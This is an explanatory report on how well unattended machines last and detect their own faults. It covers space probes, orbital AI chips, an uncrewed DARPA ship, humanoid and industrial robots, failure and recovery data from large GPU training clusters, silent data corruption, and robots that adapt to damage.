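Several companies want to put AI computers in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful but nobody can bring them back for repair. Radiation could damage their chips. When Google announced its Project Suncatcher in November 2025, it reported testing one of its AI chips in a proton beam. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at nearly three times the dose that Google expects a shielded chip to receive in a five-year mission. The accumulated dose caused no permanent failure even at the highest level tested, about 20 times the expected five-year dose.

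These results suggest that cumulative radiation damage need not rule out a five-year life. They do not cover the bit flips that single particles cause, and a short beam test can't reproduce launch vibration or years of heating and cooling. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Starcloud, a start-up that sent an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025, also described satellites that would last about five years, roughly the useful life of the chips.

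Companies can plan for such short lives by replacing whole satellites rather than parts. SpaceX already does this with its Starlink internet satellites, which it steers down to burn up after about five years. In January 2026 it asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. If each lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would take 200,000 new ones a year, or about 550 a day. Operators could leave failed chips in place and rely on the rest of the fleet as long as launches continued.

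### Why these machines lasted

Most of the long-lived machines had more capacity than they needed. Each Voyager had three sets of thrusters but needed only one, and it could lose most of its ten instruments and still be useful. Curiosity has two main computers, and its engineers switched to the second in 2013 when the first had a memory fault. Parts designed for a different job can also serve as spares. The thrusters that pointed Voyager 1's antenna from 2018 to 2024 were originally meant to correct its course as it flew past the planets.

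The moving parts also did very little work. A healthy Voyager thruster fires about 40 times a day, for a total of a second or two. Opportunity drove 45 kilometres in its whole life, about nine metres per Martian day. Ingenuity flew for just under 129 minutes in total, which is less than a warehouse robot works in one morning.

Each machine had a narrow job, so engineers could give up many of its functions and still consider it working. NASA counts Voyager 2 as a success with seven of its ten instruments off, while a factory would probably scrap a robot that had lost seven-tenths of its functions. Voyager 1's seven months without usable data were also tolerable because nothing on Earth depended on the probe finishing a task.

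Reprogramming let the engineers use the parts that still worked. From Earth, engineers can route power through another circuit or push a drill in a different way, but they can't mend a snapped gear or clear a blocked tube. Reprogramming works only while the radio, a computer and enough of the other parts still function.

### The machines that did not last

People remember Voyager and Opportunity because they lasted, but other spacecraft failed before or just after they arrived. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, and Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in 1999. The British lander Beagle 2 reached the surface in December 2003, a month before Opportunity, and never sent a signal. Photographs from orbit later showed that its solar panels had not fully opened, a fault that probably left its antenna covered and that a technician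 on site might have fixed by hand.

Judging durability only from the machines that survived is survivorship bias, and it can make a design look more durable than it is. Suppose 1,000 spacecraft fail at a constant rate, with a mean time between failures of ten years. Under the exponential formula, 1,000 × e^(−4.9), or about seven, would still be running after 49 years. Someone who studied only those seven might credit their design, even though it was no better than that of the 993 that failed.

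NASA built two Voyagers and both are still running, so luck is a poor explanation for their survival. At the same failure rate, and if the two failed independently, the chance of both lasting this long would be about 1 in 18,000. Good design and constant care from Earth must explain much of it. The record of the twin Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, is more mixed. Spirit landed three weeks before Opportunity, got stuck in soft sand in 2009 and stopped communicating in 2010. It lasted about six years, while Opportunity lasted about fourteen, and the difference had much to do with where each of them drove.

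Planned lifetimes also make it seem more surprising than it is when machines last much longer. A machine planned for a 90-day mission is designed so that it will almost certainly last 90 days. If engineers wanted a 95% chance of that and the failure rate were constant, the machine would need an average life of 90/0.051 days, or nearly five years. Foust notes that NASA's missions routinely outlive their plans. Both of its working Mars orbiters are more than 20 years old, and the Earth-observing satellite Terra, which NASA was shutting down at the end of November 2026, had run for nearly 27 years on a six-year plan.

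### Would heavier work wear them out?

These lifetimes probably apply fairly well to sealed computers but poorly to robots that lift, grip and walk. Engineers estimate that a ball bearing's life in revolutions is inversely proportional to the cube of its load, so doubling the load cuts the life to an eighth. A busy robot wears out its bearings faster both because it carries more and because it turns its joints more often. A robot arm that moves one box every six seconds around the clock makes more than five million lifts a year.

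Varied work adds risks that have little to do with wear. Featureless sand ended Ingenuity's flights and soft sand trapped Spirit, even though specialists chose the routes. A robot that repairs roofs or clears rubble would meet unfamiliar conditions far more often and have less chance to stop for two days while someone worked out what to do.

Defiant, a 55-metre ship built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is the closest thing to a test of heavy machinery without hands-on maintenance. It has no cabins or passageways because nobody is meant to be aboard. A ship is much harder to leave unattended than a space probe because it has engines and pumps and operates in salt water. DARPA's *NOMARS At-sea Demo* (2025) describes reliability without a crew as "the new hardest problem". DARPA designed Defiant to operate for up to a year at sea without human intervention.

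The trials have achieved much less than that so far. In September 2025 Defiant made its first ocean passage, travelling more than 1,100 nautical miles down the US west coast in five days. At Port Hueneme in California it practised refuelling at sea, high-speed turns and docking under its own control, then went back out to continue the endurance trial. In March 2026 it was off Long Beach, where the team was testing changes to its control software, according to a caption to DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026).

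In November 2026 the boat company Arc announced that it would supply Defiant with a new electrical system meant to detect and recover from its own faults. Arc also promises that operators will be able to start the high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to require a technician. Its press release, published in Seapower as *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), gives the ship's endurance as up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's original figure.

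## How much upkeep do today's robots and AI computers need?

Most robots and AI computers work where technicians can reach them, so they do not have to last as long as a Voyager probe. Their owners care more about how often they stop, how quickly someone can get them running again and how much that costs. Robot makers publish little about this, but AI companies have published much more, partly because one faulty chip can stall tens of thousands of others.

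### Humanoid robots at work

The US company Figure kept its second humanoid robot, Figure 02, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and put them on a fixture, within 5 millimetres of the right position, for industrial robot arms to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 90,000 parts loaded and over 1,250 hours of running time. That running time equals about 125 shifts, or seven months of 40-hour weeks.

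The forearm of the Figure 02 robot failed more often than any other part. The parts for three directions of movement and their electronics had to fit into a narrow space that is hard to keep cool. A circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, and some of the cables flexed as the robot moved. In the next model, Figure 03, its maker removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer, which left fewer parts to fail.

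Figure describes its hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no number, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. 1,250 hours is also a short test. The imaginary robot with forty joints and an MTBF of 500 hours would break down only two or three times in that period. Even if Figure 02 had not failed at all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its MTBF was above about 420 hours.

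Figure also set a target of no human interventions per shift, such as pausing or resetting the robot, but its account does not give the actual number. The robot loaded 90,000 parts at three per car, which makes 30,000 loads, or one every two and a half minutes of running time. The job required a cycle of 84 seconds. The gap suggests that the robot was not loading parts at full speed all day, but it may include time spent waiting for the production line, so it isn't a measure of breakdowns.

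Figure has since retired all its Figure 02 robots. The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026) describes the next stage at Spartanburg, in which Figure 03 will take unsorted components out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley. This will test the new wrist, but the movements and loads are different, so a lower failure rate would not by itself prove that the redesign worked. A company that replaces each model before its robots are old may also learn very little about how they age.

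Digit robots, made by another US company, Agility Robotics, move bins and feed machines in warehouses and factories. The company says they have run for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to The Robot Report. That is about 52 times the total at BMW, but the hours are spread over many robots, so the total is weaker evidence about wear than it seems.

Agility assumes that each of its Digit robots will last five years. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) reports that the company has agreed to supply 1,000 fifth-generation Digits for three years, at $100,000 per robot per year. The materials for each fourth-generation robot cost $125,000. The venture capital firm Dynamo puts the rent at $8,500 a month, including maintenance, so Agility rather than the customer pays for repairs. Dynamo calculates that Digit costs the same as human labour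 if it works about 330 hours a month, roughly two shifts a day.

By those figures, each robot would have to work for nearly 20,000 hours, about 16 times the running time at BMW and almost a third of what Agility's entire fleet has done so far. Technicians can replace parts along the way, but the cost depends heavily on how often they have to. If each of the 1,000 robots worked 330 hours a month and had an MTBF of 500 hours, the fleet would break down about 7,900 times a year, or 22 times a day. At eight hours per repair, that would keep about 30 technicians busy full time. With an MTBF of 5,000 hours, three technicians could do the work.

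Better data may come soon from Agility, which listed its shares in November 2026. Black expects the company's quarterly reports to cover mechanical problems as well as sales. But China shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, so even a full account from Agility would cover a small part of the global fleet.

### Batteries

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) puts humanoid battery life at about 90 minutes to five hours per charge. A robot that runs for two hours and then charges for one, for example, can work at most 16 hours a day, even if it never breaks down. A factory would need three of them to keep two posts staffed around the clock.

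The fourth version of Digit has "a 16-hour operating time based on a standard charge", according to The Robot Report. Given how long other humanoids run on a charge, this probably means a working day with charging breaks rather than 16 hours on one charge. Black reports that the fifth version charges faster and works longer between charges. Figure 03 charges wirelessly, which Figure expects will make it available more of the time, and some other humanoids can swap their own batteries.

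Frequent charging also wears batteries out. At 330 working hours a month, a robot with a five-hour battery needs about 800 charges a year, and one with a 90-minute battery needs about 2,600. Lithium-ion cells typically lose around a fifth of their capacity after 500 to a few thousand full charges. Over five years, most humanoids on this schedule would probably need at least one new battery, and some would need several.

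### Ordinary industrial arms

The welding arms next to Figure 02 are a much older kind of machine and are easier to maintain. A typical industrial arm has six joints, while a humanoid has a few dozen. The arm runs on mains power, so it has no main battery to wear out, and it stands on a fixed base, so it can't fall over. It also repeats the same movement thousands of times, so engineers can work out the load on each gear and choose parts that can bear it.

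A six-joint arm built with the same joints as the imaginary forty-joint robot would have an MTBF of about 3,300 hours instead of 500, just because it has fewer joints. Makers of industrial arms often quote MTBFs of tens of thousands of hours for the whole arm, and factories commonly keep one for ten years or more. During that time, technicians replace its gearbox grease, worn cables and the backup batteries for the memory that records each joint's position.

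Humanoid makers can copy some of this, including the better gears and the service schedules, but they can't easily copy the repetition, because a humanoid's main attraction is that it can do several jobs. A robot that lifts bins in the morning and feeds a machine in the afternoon puts more varied loads on its joints, so its maker will find it harder to predict which part will fail first.

### How often AI computers fail

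Companies train large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A server usually holds eight GPUs, and a large training job may use thousands of servers. The GPUs process the training data in steps and combine their results after each step. Each GPU needs the others' results to continue, so one faulty GPU normally stops them all. Engineers then restart the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state, and repeat any work done since it was saved.

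*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. For a cluster of that size, the rate was 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

A later job at Meta did better. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. With roughly 4,000 servers, that still meant nine interruptions a day. Recovery was quick enough for the job to spend 95–97% of its time on useful training. The team recorded 678 interruptions in all:

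| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU calculations | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Faults in the operating system's core | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
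| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The causes that clearly involve hardware add up to only about 65%, so the higher figure must include some of the vaguer ones, such as reboots. The cause is often hard to find. A timeout, for instance, may come from a broken cable, a crashed program or a healthy GPU waiting for a faulty one.

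The main causes of interruptions also change over time. Faulty GPU calculations fell from the most common cause to the fourth after Meta fixed particular faults and began removing bad GPUs more quickly. Internal connection faults, which had been negligible, rose to second. Some drives failed because a bug in their built-in software stopped them from accepting new data. Maintenance caused 42 interruptions, more than the network did.

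An earlier Meta study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), found the same instability over a longer period. It covered two clusters with a total of 24,000 older A100 GPUs for 11 months. On the larger cluster, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day. It rose and fell as engineers fixed a software fault, added a check that exposed hidden problems and dealt with a few servers whose network links kept failing. So upkeep includes constant work on software as well as replacing parts.

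Most users of these clusters never noticed a hardware failure. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of the jobs on the larger cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of its running time. This is because a job that uses thousands of GPUs is much more likely to include a faulty one.

### Failures at 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, but their own smaller job implies a lower rate. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs on 12,500 eight-GPU servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes.

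One possible explanation is that the estimates start from different clusters. Scaling up the failure rates that Meta has reported gives these results:

| Source of the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger research cluster (A100 GPUs) | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Llama 3 training | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Smaller research cluster (A100 GPUs) | 2.34 | 49 minutes |
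| Later job on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |

The 18-minute estimate matches the larger research cluster almost exactly, and the 30-minute estimate matches Llama 3. But Salpekar and colleagues say their figure comes from production data and do not show the calculation, so the match could be a coincidence. The failure rate per server might also rise in very large jobs, which have longer and more complicated networks.

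Kokolis and colleagues found that failure rates differed nearly threefold between their two clusters of the same design. Technicians also replaced GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster, and the researchers suggest that its workloads may have been harder on the chips. An estimate for 100,000 GPUs could therefore be off by a factor of three if it assumes the wrong kind of work.

### Restarting part of a job

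Restarting a whole training job on about 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes in Meta's tests. Reconnecting the GPUs to one another took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs, and the first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. If a failure happens every 18 minutes and each restart takes ten, eight minutes are left for training, or 44% of the time. Repeating the work done since the last checkpoint would reduce this further.

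Meta's new method limits the restart to the part of the job that failed. It divides the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, called replicas. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data, and after every step the replicas combine their results so that all the copies stay the same. When a GPU fails, recovery goes like this:

1. The other replicas wait up to 60 seconds for a response, then drop the replica that contains the faulty GPU.
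2. The remaining 11 replicas reconnect, finish the interrupted step and carry on training.
3. Meanwhile, the system finds a replacement for the faulty hardware and restarts the dropped replica.
4. The restarted replica copies the current model from a healthy one while the others train the next step. It adds zeros to the combined result of that step, then receives the same update as the others and is back in line with them.

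Salpekar and colleagues calculate the benefit for an 18-minute period with one failure:

- all training stops for 3 minutes
- for the next 7 minutes, 11 of the 12 replicas work, which is worth 7 × 11/12 = 6.4 minutes of full training
- all 12 replicas work for the last 8 minutes
- useful time is (6.4 + 8)/18 = 80%

The evidence for the three-minute stop is a single full-scale test in which the team deliberately shut down one replica. Training stopped for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. The team traced 90 seconds of the delay to two faults and found ways to fix them, which would cut the total to about three minutes, but it had not yet repeated the test. With the measured delays, useful time would be about 72%.

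The gain also depends on which failure rate is right. With a failure every 50 minutes, restarting the whole job would leave 80% of the time for training, and the new method would raise this to 93%. On 100,000 GPUs, that 13-point gain equals the work of 13,000 GPUs training without interruption, so the new method would still be worth having, but the old one would be quite workable.

Dropping and restoring replicas could harm the model, because some training steps use less data than others. The team tested this on 256 GPUs with much smaller models. Training results fluctuated somewhat after failures, but the finished models were about as good as those trained without interruption. Repeating the comparison at full size would be too expensive for almost any company.

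### Power and cooling

An H100, the type of GPU in Meta's full-scale test, draws up to 700 watts. About 98,000 of them can draw nearly 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network or the cooling equipment. Almost all of this energy turns into heat, and without working cooling the chips must slow down or switch off within minutes.

When a fault stops every GPU at once, the load on the power supply drops abruptly, so a large AI computer needs a power supply that can cope with failures as well as normal work. Meta uses a system that smooths out these swings, and that system caused 45 of the 90 seconds of avoidable delay in the test.

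Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's smaller job, and the team listed none under power cuts. This is probably because operators maintain cooling and power systems carefully, with backup equipment and staff on site. The count also gives a fault in one server the same weight as one that shuts down a whole building.

### How long do GPUs last?

*FFTrainer* (2025) puts the mean time between failures of most GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or nine to eleven years. As with hard drives, this describes a failure rate rather than a lifespan, and it implies that 8–10% of GPUs fail in a year of continuous use. Among 100,000 GPUs, one would fail every 48 to 60 minutes on average.

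Nobody has yet seen how today's GPUs behave at ten years old. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so even the oldest H100s have run for little more than four years. Cloud companies commonly spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. They do this partly because servers wear out and partly because an owner may replace a working GPU when a newer one can do the same calculations with less electricity.

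Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite a study in which H100 GPUs had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s. The H100s had 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s had 40, which may explain part of the difference, since errors can occur in more places when there is more memory. Kokolis and colleagues list wear among the likely causes of GPU memory errors, alongside manufacturing defects, heat and cosmic rays, so an error count alone isn't enough to tell how much of the problem will get worse with age.

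### Workarounds and repairs

Meta's recovery method keeps a job running but doesn't fix the faulty GPU. Whether someone has to repair it depends on what went wrong. Kim and colleagues distinguish failures that can be fixed by restarting the program on the same hardware from those that require a reset, a repair or a replacement. A restart was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance. In a study of 256 GPUs, it could resolve 73%. The two studies differ too much for either to give a reliable general figure, but in both, a restart couldn't fix a substantial share of failures.

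Restarting a job on faulty hardware can lead to repeated failures and disrupt other jobs. Kokolis and colleagues describe a job on 1,024 GPUs that failed and restarted 35 times. Because it had high priority, it displaced other jobs 548 times. To avoid this, Meta's software checks each server every five minutes and, if it fails an important check, takes it out of use until it is fixed.

Computers that run finished models for users can also work around a fault. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that moves users' requests off a failed chip and reconnects the others. With a model running on 80 chips, this took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart. If the failed chip held the only copy of some part of the model, the system can load that part onto another chip or, in a large enough installation, do without it with little loss of accuracy.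 Li and colleagues assume that the failed chip may never return to service. Each chip lost leaves one fewer to serve the same number of users.

*SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of 2,144 AI chips of a new type in which working around a fault was much faster than repairing it. Better software cut the average time to get a job running again from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes. The team also cut the time to return a faulty server to use from 116 hours to about 12. Software can diagnose the server, request a repair and test the result, but a broken part still needs replacing.

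Repair time determines how many spares a cluster needs. In a cluster of 12,500 servers with 29 failures a day, about 140 servers would be out of use at any moment if each took 116 hours to return to service. Cutting that time to 12 hours would reduce the number to about 14, freeing more than 100 servers for work even if servers failed just as often.

Li and colleagues also cite IBM's figure that 2–5% of servers in its AI clusters have hardware failures each month. Meta's later job had a similar rate of about 5.4 hardware interruptions per 100 servers per month (2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware). The two companies may define failures differently, and some of these servers would have recovered after a reset.

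These rates are far higher than in Project Natick, where 0.7% of the sealed servers failed in two years. At IBM's rates, a similar share would fail in four to eleven days. Microsoft's undersea servers were ordinary machines without dense racks of AI chips, and a brief hardware fault in an AI server is less serious than a permanent failure. Still, the difference is large enough that Natick's success is weak evidence of how long an AI data centre could run without repairs.

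Spare servers can hide these failures for a while. Microsoft kept 3.37% of its cluster's capacity in reserve. If 2–5% of servers failed permanently each month and nobody repaired them, that reserve would last three to seven weeks, and 22–46% of the original servers would be out of use after a year. The decline would be slower if many of the faults cleared after a reset, but software would still have fewer working machines to switch to each month until someone supplied replacements.

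## Can a machine tell that it is failing?

A fault must be found before software can move work off a failed chip or a technician can replace a worn gear. Self-diagnosis means that a machine detects and locates its own faults, and predicts future ones. Machines do this well when a fault stops them or changes something they measure, but much less well when a wrong result looks normal or the fault is in the equipment that does the checking.

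### Four ways to check

A built-in test compares a part's response with a known right answer. When a computer starts, for example, it can write a pattern into its memory and read it back. Many industrial controllers also have a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts the computer if the main program stops sending the timer a regular signal. Built-in tests find only the kinds of fault their designers thought of, and only if the fault shows up during the test. A cable that loses contact when a robot's arm is fully stretched will pass a test run with the arm folded.

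Software can also compare sensor readings with a model's predictions. Suppose a model of a robot's elbow predicts that the motor needs 2 amps to lift the forearm, and a sensor measures 3. Engineers call the 1-amp difference a residual, and the software reports a fault if the residual stays above a set limit. The pattern of residuals can help locate the fault. Dry gears raise the current in every movement, while a stuck position sensor keeps reporting one angle while the current changes. But an unexpectedly heavy box also raises the current, so the model must account for the load.

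Comparing a machine with identical ones doing the same work can reveal a fault without a model of how the machine should behave. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a training job that ran on 60 servers. When a GPU in one of them failed, the number of hardware signals reaching that server's processor fell from about 300,000 per half-minute to 100,000 or fewer, while the counts on the other servers stayed steady. The drop came at the moment of failure, so it could help locate the fault but not predict it.

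Voting between sensors doesn't require a model of the machine. If three sensors measure the same pressure and read 5.0, 5.1 and 9.4 bar, software can use the middle value and mark the third sensor as suspect. With only two sensors, it can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is wrong. Voting can also fail when a common cause, such as ice, affects most of the sensors.

Predictive maintenance depends on forecasting a part's remaining useful life from signs of wear. Suppose the play in a robot's gearbox has grown from 0.10 to 0.16 millimetres in 3,000 hours, and the robot becomes too imprecise at 0.20 millimetres. At the same rate, the gearbox has 2,000 hours left. If the future rate could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5 times the past rate, the forecast becomes 1,300 to 2,700 hours.

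Wear that suddenly speeds up can ruin such a forecast. In the cluster that *From Detection to Recovery* covers, one GPU kept replacing bad rows of its memory with spare ones. The count rose slowly at first, then passed 200 within a week and reached 254. The GPU never reported an error, but the server eventually stopped recognizing it and the operators had to replace it. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, advises owners that they can ignore errors the hardware has corrected. The analysts also searched 751 measurements for early signs of ten other GPU failures, but no single one stood out consistently. Another 11 failures in the cluster left no error code that identified the faulty server.

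### How much does a check need to catch?

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that a machine's own checks detect. It matters most for equipment that does nothing until an emergency, such as a brake that should stop a robot arm when someone steps into its path. If the brake fails quietly, nobody finds out until the next test or the next emergency. Engineers estimate the risk with a standard approximation:

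average chance of failure on demand ≈ undetected dangerous failure rate × test interval / 2

The division by two is there because a fault can arise at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Suppose the brake develops dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours:

- with no self-checks, the chance is 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.044, or about 4.4%
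- with 90% coverage, only a tenth of the faults stay hidden, so the chance is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, or about 0.44%

The brake would fail in about one emergency in 23 without the self-checks and one in 230 with them. Testing the brake every five weeks instead of every year would help about as much.

The calculation assumes that the yearly test finds every remaining fault, and that when a fault is detected, either someone repairs it immediately or the machine stops until they do. The coverage figure is often an estimate. Engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out which ones the checks would detect, so a failure nobody listed doesn't lower the figure.

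A check that catches almost everything can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose an operator has 100,000 GPUs, of which 1 in 1,000 is faulty. A test detects 99% of the faulty ones but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy ones:

- 100 GPUs are faulty, and the test flags 99 of them
- 99,900 GPUs are healthy, and the test flags 999 of them
- 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%

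If the operator sent every flagged GPU for repair, about ten would be healthy for each faulty one. Making the test less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but miss more faults. A better solution is to give the flagged GPUs a second test. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, about 91% of the GPUs that fail both tests are faulty. Repeating the same test may not help, because whatever caused the false alarm might cause it again.

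### Wrong answers without an error message

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces wrong results without raising an error. For example, a GPU can add two numbers incorrectly and pass the result to thousands of other GPUs.

In Meta's training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers. Finding a cause took several hours to several days. Some of the errors were visible because the calculations broke down and returned "not a number". In one case of silent corruption, 32 neighbouring values among the model's 2 trillion suddenly jumped above 10 million. The engineers worked out which server had been handling those values, then used diagnostic tools to confirm that it was faulty. They also built a test that runs the same training several times with all randomness removed, because a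 healthy server should then produce identical results every time.

Meta's tool for diagnosing hangs, in which a job stops making progress, is far quicker. When one GPU stalls, others wait for it, and still others wait for those. The tool collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, maps which ones are waiting for which, and follows the chain to its end. The analysis takes less than five seconds. The team tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the faulty server in 97.8% of them. In the rest, it included the server in a short list of possible causes.

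A hang can be traced to the faulty server, but a wrong number mixes with the other servers' results and may cause trouble much later. The 97.8% figure covers only failures that the team chose because they would hang the job, so it does not measure the tool's coverage of GPU faults in general.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs at ByteDance that had silently corrupted data. The usual stress tests, which run intensive calculations on made-up data, missed more than 60% of such GPUs. A fault may affect only one type of circuit in the chip and appear only with particular numbers. When the team replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs went wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

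Such faults are easy to mistake for software bugs. ByteDance's engineers restarted a training job ten times from the same saved copy. The first two runs showed sudden jumps in the model's error, the next two were normal, and later runs jumped again at different points. A programming mistake would normally cause jumps at the same point each time.

Testing new GPUs more thoroughly would not solve the problem. Only a quarter of the faults were found before the chips entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. After analysis, the GPU maker blamed electrical stress from heavy use, which gradually changes the circuits' resistance.

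Zheng and colleagues split the cluster into two groups and give both the same data. With randomness removed, the groups' results should match to the last bit, so the first mismatch shows roughly where the fault is. The operator can remove the affected group and resume training within an hour, then find the exact GPU within another hour. ByteDance has used this system in 40 incidents.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another ByteDance system, which checks calculations while training continues. If C is the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, the row sums of C should equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. Comparing the two takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. But computers round their results, so the two sides often differ slightly even on a healthy chip. The system therefore treats a large difference only as a warning.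 It repeats the suspicious calculation when a GPU is idle and reports a fault only if the two results differ.

The two-test solution to the false-alarm problem slowed training by only 0.86%. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Other methods found only one more incident in the same work, though some corruption may have gone undetected.

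Lei and colleagues report that chip makers' diagnostic tests detect about 70% of faulty GPUs, while the tests in Zheng and colleagues' study caught less than 40%. The figures probably come from different tests and different groups of GPUs. Both may be too high, since nobody can count the faulty GPUs that every method has missed.

Once software has detected a corrupted step, it may be able to undo the damage. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately introduced intermittent faults while training small language models. Some faults disturbed training briefly, and others permanently changed the model. Recalculating the latest training step was an effective remedy, presumably because an intermittent fault seldom recurs at the same point in the calculation.

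A GPU can also produce correct results too slowly. *GUARD*, a paper about monitoring large training clusters, warns that standard health checks often miss this because they mainly test whether a machine works correctly. One slow server can hold back every other server in a training job.

### Robots that adapt to damage

Damage to a robot's body is often easier to detect than a wrong number, because it changes how the robot moves. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University described a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape from its movements. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 simulated bodies that could explain the result. It then chose the next movement as the one for which the simulations' predictions differed most. After 16 movements, it used the best simulation to plan how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot could use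 the same process to detect the shorter leg and produce a new gait.

A robot can also recover without diagnosing the damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a catalogue of about 13,000 gaits prepared in simulation. When a leg broke, the robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed and adjusted its estimates for similar gaits. It stopped when a gait came within 10% of the highest speed it then predicted for any gait. With legs shortened, unpowered or missing, the robot reached 0.17–0.24 metres per second, compared with at most 0.05 for a standard gait.

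Newer controllers adapt while the robot keeps moving. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one neural network on about 100,000 randomly generated robots in simulation. It bases each movement on many seconds of recent motion, while earlier controllers used a few tenths of a second, so it can change its gait when a motor stops responding as before. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes a controller for a robot made of self-contained leg modules. After the researchers removed one hind leg, both hind legs, or all but a single module, this controller moved the robot forward better than the original controller did.

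Soft robots are a harder case because their materials change even in normal use. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, built a robot wrist from six flexible plastic lattices. A camera inside measures how far the wrist has bent, and software converts this into an estimate of force. A cut or burn makes that conversion wrong. The team's method combines 30 ready-made predictions for different kinds of damage and adjusts their weights to fit new measurements. The wrist guided an arm along a curved surface and kept contact for 85% of the path both before and after the damage, averaged over three trials. Without the adjustment, the damaged wrist could not finish the path.

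| Machine | Damage or change | Time to adapt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged robot | Shortened, unpowered or missing legs | Median 66 seconds and 8 trials | Cully and colleagues |
| Four-legged robot | One knee locked | 2–3 seconds | Liu and colleagues |
| Four-legged robot | Lower legs cut off | 7–8 seconds | Liu and colleagues |
| Robot on two legs without ankle motors | Unfamiliar, unstable body | Walked on the third trial | Liu and colleagues |
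| One soft actuator | Cuts and burns | 37 seconds | Avtges and colleagues |
| Soft wrist | Cuts, burns and glue repairs | About 65 seconds | Avtges and colleagues |

These times exclude the preparation, which included millions of simulated movements for the six-legged robot. Liu and colleagues' results are also single demonstrations, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does. A caption in their paper gives the time after losing the lower legs as tens of seconds, rather than 7–8 seconds.

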